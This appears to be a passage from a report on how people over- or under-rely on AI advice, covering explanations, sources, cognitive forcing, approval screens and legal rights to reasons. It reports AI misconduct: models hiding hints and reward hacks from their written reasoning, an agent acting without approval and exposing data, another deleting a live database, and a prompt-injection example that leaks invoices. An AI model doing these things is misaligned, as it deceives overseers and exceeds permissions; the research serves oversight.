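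A good reason might be "kidney function 28, tested yesterday at 07:00; the full dose needs at least 30". The doctor can check this by opening the test result. She may also notice that the advice doesn't fit this patient, who was dehydrated yesterday morning and has had three litres of fluid since. She can then contest it by ordering a new test, and show the result to anyone who asks why she kept the full dose. Because the assistant seems not to account for dehydration, she will also check its kidney advice more carefully for patients who have just arrived.

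The doctor needs a true statement about the patient to check the dose, and a true account of what led to the assistant's advice to learn when the assistant is likely to fail. A system can supply one without the other. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for any details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the system arrived at it. Most chatbot explanations are of this kind.

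### Refusing good advice and accepting bad advice

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large American hospital. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the results into account in their final judgement, and they put in extra work to relate the results to their own knowledge. The radiologists who assessed breast cancer and bone age did not do this work and generally left the results out of their decisions.

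This was a field study of one hospital, and its departments differed in their tools and work, so it cannot show how much of the neglect was due to the missing reasons. People who think poorly of unexplained advice also do not always ignore it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

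Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. When Theta gave only an answer, participants made both errors, rejecting about a third of its correct answers and accepting 78% of its wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its correct ones. People would probably do better with ordinary questions. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no explanation. One found an answer without an explanation "too hard to trust".

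In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent posted its answer without the colleague's approval, and the answer was wrong. The employee who asked acted on it, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and it prompted a security review, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

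Meta's spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew it was a bot, and that "other checks" would have prevented the exposure. The same is true of nearly every harmful recommendation, and the statement leaves out how hard the check would have been. Employees usually ask technical questions because they cannot easily work out the answers themselves. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that other security problems made the incident worse. The published accounts do not include the agent's reply, so it is unclear whether it gave reasons. The employee would have had little to check if it gave none, and may have become more confident if it gave plausible ones.

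### Explanations that persuade

The obvious remedy is to make systems explain their advice, and early experiments seemed to support it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared eight of these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its help. In one, people working alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time, compared with about 75% for people with the AI's help and 87% for the AI alone. An explanation can raise scores in such a test merely by persuading people to agree with the AI more often, since someone who always agreed without reading anything would have scored 87%.

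Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations from AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI's answer.

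For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person wrote them instead of the AI.

Two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figures. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better than those without when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books themselves, and they learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount its arguments.

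Romeo and Conti reached a similar conclusion from 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. In one study, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The review left out conference papers, where much of the research on this subject appears. The work of Bansal and colleagues was among those excluded, so the two conclusions rest on different experiments.

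*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests why explanations can backfire. In it, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw how much features of the car had contributed to that answer. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, each participant changed one correct answer to a wrong one, and only 0.6 wrong answers to correct ones.

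Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and those who did so gave up more correct answers. These indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit.

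The evidence that the explanations themselves did harm is weaker. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. Participants also rated the AI after finishing, so some may have called it competent because they had been following its advice.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so it is not surprising if people skip it. For example, an AI may explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the ingredients, but people then have to estimate the calories in each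 ingredient to check it.

The experiment tested the idea on mazes, where people had to pick the real exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept fewer. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In another version, the path turned blue where it broke through a wall, and none of the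 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

An invented example shows how such a choice works. Suppose advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check finds half the errors, and catching an error is worth 20 points. Then

value of a check = 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 point

An explanation that reduces the effort of checking from 2 points to 0.5 makes checking worthwhile. But an explanation can also change how many errors a check finds, as the table shows.

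| Situation | Advice wrong | Errors a check finds | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | Half | 1 | 2 | No |
| Explanation makes checking quick | 10% | Half | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Explanation is quick to read but misleadingly persuasive | 10% | One in five | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Checking is quick and the system has improved | 2% | Half | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

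The persuasive explanation takes as little effort to read as the useful one, but it hides errors instead of exposing them. Something like this may have happened with the beer reviews, where a highlighted phrase showed people why the AI might be right but did not draw their attention to the rest of the review. In the last row, the person is right not to check, although the remaining errors will get through.

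Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who makes it. A doctor has to do the checking, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error. If catching an error is worth only 5 points to the doctor, a check is worth 0.25 points to her, and she will skip even the quick one. In another of the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This fits the account, though few people consciously do such calculations, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't assume that they do.

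*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern when a chatbot linked each claim about data to the steps of analysis behind it. People rated correct claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, than when the chatbot gave no explanation. They also rated wrong claims as less accurate with the links than with the underlying code, probably because the steps were easier to follow.

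Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Medicine seldom offers such proof. A link to the patient's kidney test comes fairly close, since the doctor can see at a glance whether the figure is correct, but the doctor must still judge whether it justifies halving the dose. If the assistant recommends a drug because of a subtle pattern in a scan, no explanation may make the advice quick to check.

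### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked, and many now list web pages as sources. To test the effect of each, Kim and colleagues showed each participant eight replies from Theta, half of them wrong, with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would each stay the same if Theta were right more often.

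| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy, with Theta right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Participants' accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was right half the time. If Theta were right 90% of the time, explanations alone would beat sources alone, because accepting more answers helps more when most of them are correct. But someone who accepted every answer would then score 90%, so this is a poor argument that explanations help people judge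 answers.

People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One of Theta's replies put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. The details in an explanation can expose an error, but most people still missed or ignored it, even in a short paragraph.

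Sources mainly help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% of those who had sources but did not open them, though people who open sources may be more careful in other ways. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which made them worth opening.

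Real sources are less dependable. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Experts who reviewed the service's answers based on web searches objected to a source in over a third of them, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. The experts could not have identified these answers by their quality, because fluent and relevant answers also relied on poor sources.

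People also seem to check less in ordinary use. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users rarely clicked on references. ChatGPT did best, but its users still hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made them trust answers more without making them feel a need to check. When they did check, they often used the same sources as Copilot, so their check was not very independent. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) also found that naming sources raised trust more than other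 kinds of explanation did, though only for factual or technical questions.

A source can therefore provide evidence to people who read it, but it can also make a recommendation seem reliable to people who don't. Showing the doctor the relevant line of a test result beside the recommendation would help more than linking to a 60-page guideline.

Some systems state how confident they are instead of giving reasons, which could help people decide when to check an answer. But people interpret confidence differently. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some took a confidence of 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people,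 confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

Another idea is to have the AI argue against its own answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school and could mostly follow the arguments but not solve the problems. Half the AI's answers were wrong.

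| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that one-sided arguments and the AI's own reasoning make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw none, and accepted many more correct ones. People who saw arguments on both sides did best at judging wrong answers, but the improvement was about seven judgements in a hundred, and each group had only 25 people. Bansal and colleagues found no significant overall gain from showing both sides, so the idea needs a larger test.

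### When the stated reason is not the real one

A chatbot that cites a kidney test as the reason for its recommendation may have reached that recommendation in some other way. To find out, researchers change a detail in the question that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, the altered detail helped cause the new answer, and an honest explanation should mention it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on a new question, but their explanations justified the choice using the question's content and almost never mentioned the pattern.

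In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted option, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with an obvious scoring flaw that the models could exploit to earn points. The models learned to exploit it nearly every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

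These models are now well out of date, but the method shows why the problem is hard to eliminate. Developers usually train a model to give answers that are correct or that people like, and an explanation can help it do so without describing the calculation that produced the answer. Another Anthropic team traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way it had added them.

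People cannot easily tell whether a text shows how an AI reached its answer or was written afterwards to support it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether what they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the full reasoning texts and 83% of the arguments in favour of the answer, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer was known.

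Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Nolan reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. This finding is narrower than the one about hints because it concerns what a monitor could detect, not whether users get honest reasons. But a company that relies on such reasoning to supervise its agents has the same problem as the doctor, who can read only what the assistant writes.

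Someone might object that people are no better at explaining their choices. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and nearly all of them denied the researchers' suggestion that its position might have mattered. A doctor's explanation of how she reached a diagnosis may be no more accurate.

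This objection holds for a single decision. If the kidney test shows 28 and that result calls for half the dose, the patient is safe whatever led the assistant to recommend it. But the assistant's actual reason matters over many decisions. Suppose it halves the dose for everyone over 80 and then looks for a supporting test result. Most patients over 80 may have weak kidneys, so its stated reason will usually check out. The doctor will conclude that it responds to kidney function and may trust it with a 50-year-old whose kidneys are failing, but it will not warn her that he needs a lower dose. A colleague who reasoned this badly would affect only his own patients, while one model may advise thousands of doctors in the same way.

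### Legal rights to reasons

A recommendation often affects someone other than the person who receives it. For example, a bank's lending officer may refuse an applicant on an AI's advice. Several laws give the people affected a right to reasons.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can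 understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

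The ruling rejects unintelligible reasons as well as missing ones. Because it requires the principles "actually applied", it also rules out a plausible explanation invented afterwards. Customers still can't easily tell when an explanation has been invented, because only the agency can rerun the system with different data.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, which can include the output of a system that only advises. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the duty by having an employee approve what the system recommends.

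Article 86 of the AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right exists only for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and it covers most of them. It would not cover a medication assistant that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

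The right was due to start on 2 August 2026. It depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so the postponement of the high-risk rules probably delays it until 2 December 2027.

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. It cannot simply state that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, whether it used a loan officer or a complex model. Lenders can estimate how much each factor contributed to a model's output with methods like the one in the car-price experiment, but those methods only approximate what the model does.

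Unlike the European ruling, the rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough.

None of these rights helps the doctor or the loan officer while they are deciding. Romeo and Conti cite legal research which found that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act adequately addresses automation bias. But the people affected can often check a reason more easily than the professionals can. An applicant refused a loan because of her length of residence knows how long she has lived at her address. If the lender's records show two months instead of twelve years, she can spot the error as soon as she sees the figure, though Regulation B does not require the lender to show it to her.

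## Designs that make people look and judge before they accept

A reason helps a doctor only if she stops to consider it. Designers have tried to make people stop and consider by having them answer first, asking them questions, showing them contrary evidence, or letting them practise with a system that fails. They have also changed what approval requests show and tried to reduce the number of requests. Most of these designs take somebody's time, so one that catches more errors is not necessarily better.

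### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

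Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, and some had no AI. Others got one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then change it, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, or they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The results cover 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
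| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes, though they still did worse in those cases than people who had no AI. It did not make them more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. Forcing thus lost about five points when the AI was right, compared with a gain of 19 points when it was wrong. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by two or three points. The threshold is rough because the five-point loss may partly be chance. Forcing could still be worthwhile above it if following a wrong suggestion does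 more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average difference in liking was small (3.6 against 3.8 out of five) and may be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy demanding mental work. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 77% without it. In the other half of the sample, the rate was 37% with forcing and 50% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who like forcing least may therefore benefit from it most, but they would presumably be the first to switch it off.

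Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that cognitive forcing and second opinions had positive effects, while displays of uncertainty and several kinds of explanation had none. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people low in need for cognition. A photograph of a meal contains most of what a careful person needs to correct the AI, but a patient's file may not, in which case more thought would not necessarily make the judgement more accurate.

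Another design withholds part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in 2025 with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which a complete path made a wrong suggestion easy to spot. Making people work harder apparently doesn't help in itself if a design can make checking easier instead.

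### Questions and contrary evidence

A reflection machine asks people questions about a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe versions for medicine that ask why the system made its suggestion, what else could explain the findings, and what the system may have left out. If the medication assistant recommends halving the dehydrated patient's antibiotic dose, a reflection machine might ask the doctor what has changed since the patient's kidney test.

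Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", which put contrary evidence on the screen. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by showing that the kidney test was done before the patient received three litres of fluid. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, for example by showing a newer test with a normal result. They think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias.

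They concede that reflection machines do not suit decisions that take seconds, that people may come to answer the questions as a formality, and that too many defeaters would overload the doctor or lead her to ignore them. A defeater is in effect an alert, so its value depends on how often it is right. They also consider whether a reflection machine could itself mislead people, and reply that it asks questions rather than asserting facts. This reply is inadequate, because a question about a particular diagnosis brings that diagnosis to mind. The biased writing assistants may have swayed people in the same way, by determining which ideas they considered.

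There is little evidence yet on how well such questions work. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people's predictions of diabetes more accurate. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that the benefit may wear off, because people who see the same prompts repeatedly learn to respond without thinking.

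Persistent questions can also do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people's reflection. The agent was scripted to get a decision at each step, and it asked again when people hesitated. People who faced more of these demands had more doubts afterwards, while people who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed. People who already had more doubts may have hesitated more and so received more demands, which would explain part of the link. The paper recommends limiting demands and not praising an option in the same message that asks for a choice.

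### Practice with failures

People can also learn to check a system by seeing it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen failures later looked up more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

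People may learn more from seeing a failure than from a warning, since the students in the 1999 flight experiment were warned and still tended to obey their aid. But the effect can fade, as it perhaps did among the programmers who checked an agent's code.

Seeing a good system fail can also put people off using it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed them. A hospital should therefore let doctors practise on the kinds of case the assistant handles badly, and on enough others to see what it does well.

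### What an approval request should show

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so even a user who reads the request carefully will find nothing wrong with it.

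Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a request should show. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Twenty people used each of four screens:

- The plain prompt briefly described the next action.
- The detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
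- The full log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them around what the action would bring about. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction, then stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the events behind it and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

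| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Questions about the action answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them by consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse for the consequence screen. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions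 with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain those steps.

Half the actions in this study were unsafe, a proportion real users would seldom encounter. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people decided as they did in the study, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than the plain prompt. It would also block about 58 more legitimate actions and take nearly five hours longer in total. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for renaming files. People would probably also become less careful as unsafe requests became rarer.

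The statement on the consequence screen comes from a monitor, a program that records the agent's actions, not its description of them. The monitor also tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of every file the agent used to make it, so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoices whatever the agent calls it. If part of the history is missing, the monitor reports the file's origin as unknown. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could develop automation bias towards the monitor itself, and they propose testing whether reviewers notice a wrong statement.

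### Rules that people set in advance

Someone who always gives the same answer to a kind of request could state it once as a rule. In Yan's experiment, 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions from an assistant's simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 decided on every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

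| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person (average) | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules (average) | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules cut requests by about 40%, but people who set them blocked a smaller share of the unnecessary actions than people who decided case by case, by 20.1 percentage points (95% range 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between rules and automated review could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules also did not clearly save time, although the time spent setting them would matter less over a longer period.

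Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 245 unnecessary actions, 199 came back to them as requests, and they approved 133 of these (67%). The people who decided case by case approved 40%. If the rule-setters had approved requests at that rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the unnecessary actions, about the same as the case-by-case group. Their weaker protection therefore came from their later approvals, since "allow" rules let through only 15 unnecessary actions.

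It is unclear why they approved so many requests. People inclined to refuse could have chosen "never" and so received no requests, leaving more lenient people to answer, but this cannot explain why the group blocked less in total. Setting rules may also have made people feel protected, though the experiment did not test this. Yan assigned some later participants directly to the rules group, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants assigned at random.

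A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People could not have known this beforehand, and across all categories "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Yan suggests that an assistant could propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm them. The assistant could also give the user a few seconds to cancel a reversible action before taking it.

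### Asking less often

Companies can also have agents ask for approval less often by changing which actions need it. Of the 21 agent products in the April 2026 survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 16 let users limit where the agent can act, 15 ask for approval as it works, and 14 let users write rules.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
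| Approving a whole plan | The user makes one decision with the purpose in view | The agent may depart from the plan or encounter something it did not foresee |
| Confining the agent to a safe workspace | Actions inside need no approval, and the limits hold when nobody is watching | The agent cannot do work that needs outside access, and can still spoil what is inside |
| Automated review | A program can check every action without getting tired | Attackers may deceive it, and one weakness can affect every decision |

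Approving the plan would not have helped in the invoice example, because "Reconcile the invoices and send the auditor a report" is a sensible plan and the agent went wrong while carrying it out. People can also overlook errors in a plan.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions would help people find such errors. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but did not do reliably better than people who answered no questions. An adjusted analysis suggested that they judged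 the work less accurately than the group without questions. The experiment gives little reason to add either kind of question, although participants found the questions about changes more helpful.

A safe workspace does not depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to set its limits well. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes to limits that gave the agent access to real data during development work. Limits also tend to loosen, because each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and the survey found no principled way to narrow it again. A company could make such permissions expire, though the agent would then make some extra requests.

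Automated review has the strongest results so far. Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 testers did. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions without human approval, and tested it on agents built from two small language models. Under attack, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the monitor, and in six and seven with it. The monitor also caused each agent to complete four fewer of 120 harmless runs. When it had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain action, the agents completed only 77% of harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring uncertain cases to a person and telling that person what is missing.

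Such referrals help only if the person then decides well. Yan's automated review referred all seven unnecessary actions to the participants and let through only necessary ones, so it made no mistakes that mattered for safety. The participants still approved 46% of the unnecessary actions.

### Do language models trust other tools too much?

An automated reviewer may get information from other programs. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models accept such information uncritically. The models inspected pairs of functions from real software, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They also received notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were true, some falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and some falsely listed an existing check as missing. The study covered 16,572 inspections by models from four companies.

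False assurances from the tool reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The models therefore deferred too much mainly when the tool reported that all was well. A safety reviewer needs the opposite, because wrongly accepting such a report lets the harmful action through.

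Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. A better method was to check each note against the code separately and then show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and another's by about half as much, though the second gain could be chance. Liu and Gao tested only C and C++ functions taken out of their wider programs, so the size of the effect may differ for agents' actions. But Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted a model's written assurance that its surroundings were simulated. A reviewer should therefore work from recorded events where it can, and check any assurance that another program gives it.

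### Four premises of human oversight

Legislators and companies often rely on a person to keep an autonomous system safe. This works only if, for each harmful action, the person sees it in time, attends to it, can judge whether it is right, and can stop it. If each condition is met 90% of the time when the earlier ones are met, the person stops about 66% of harmful actions (0.9⁴).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses each premise for high-risk systems. Like the logging duties, it will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

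| Premise | What Article 14 requires the system to let people do | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the action | Monitor the system and detect anomalies | The assistant lowers a dose at night without a record |
| She attends to it | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | She has approved 50 similar requests |
| She can judge it | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The request does not show where the file came from |
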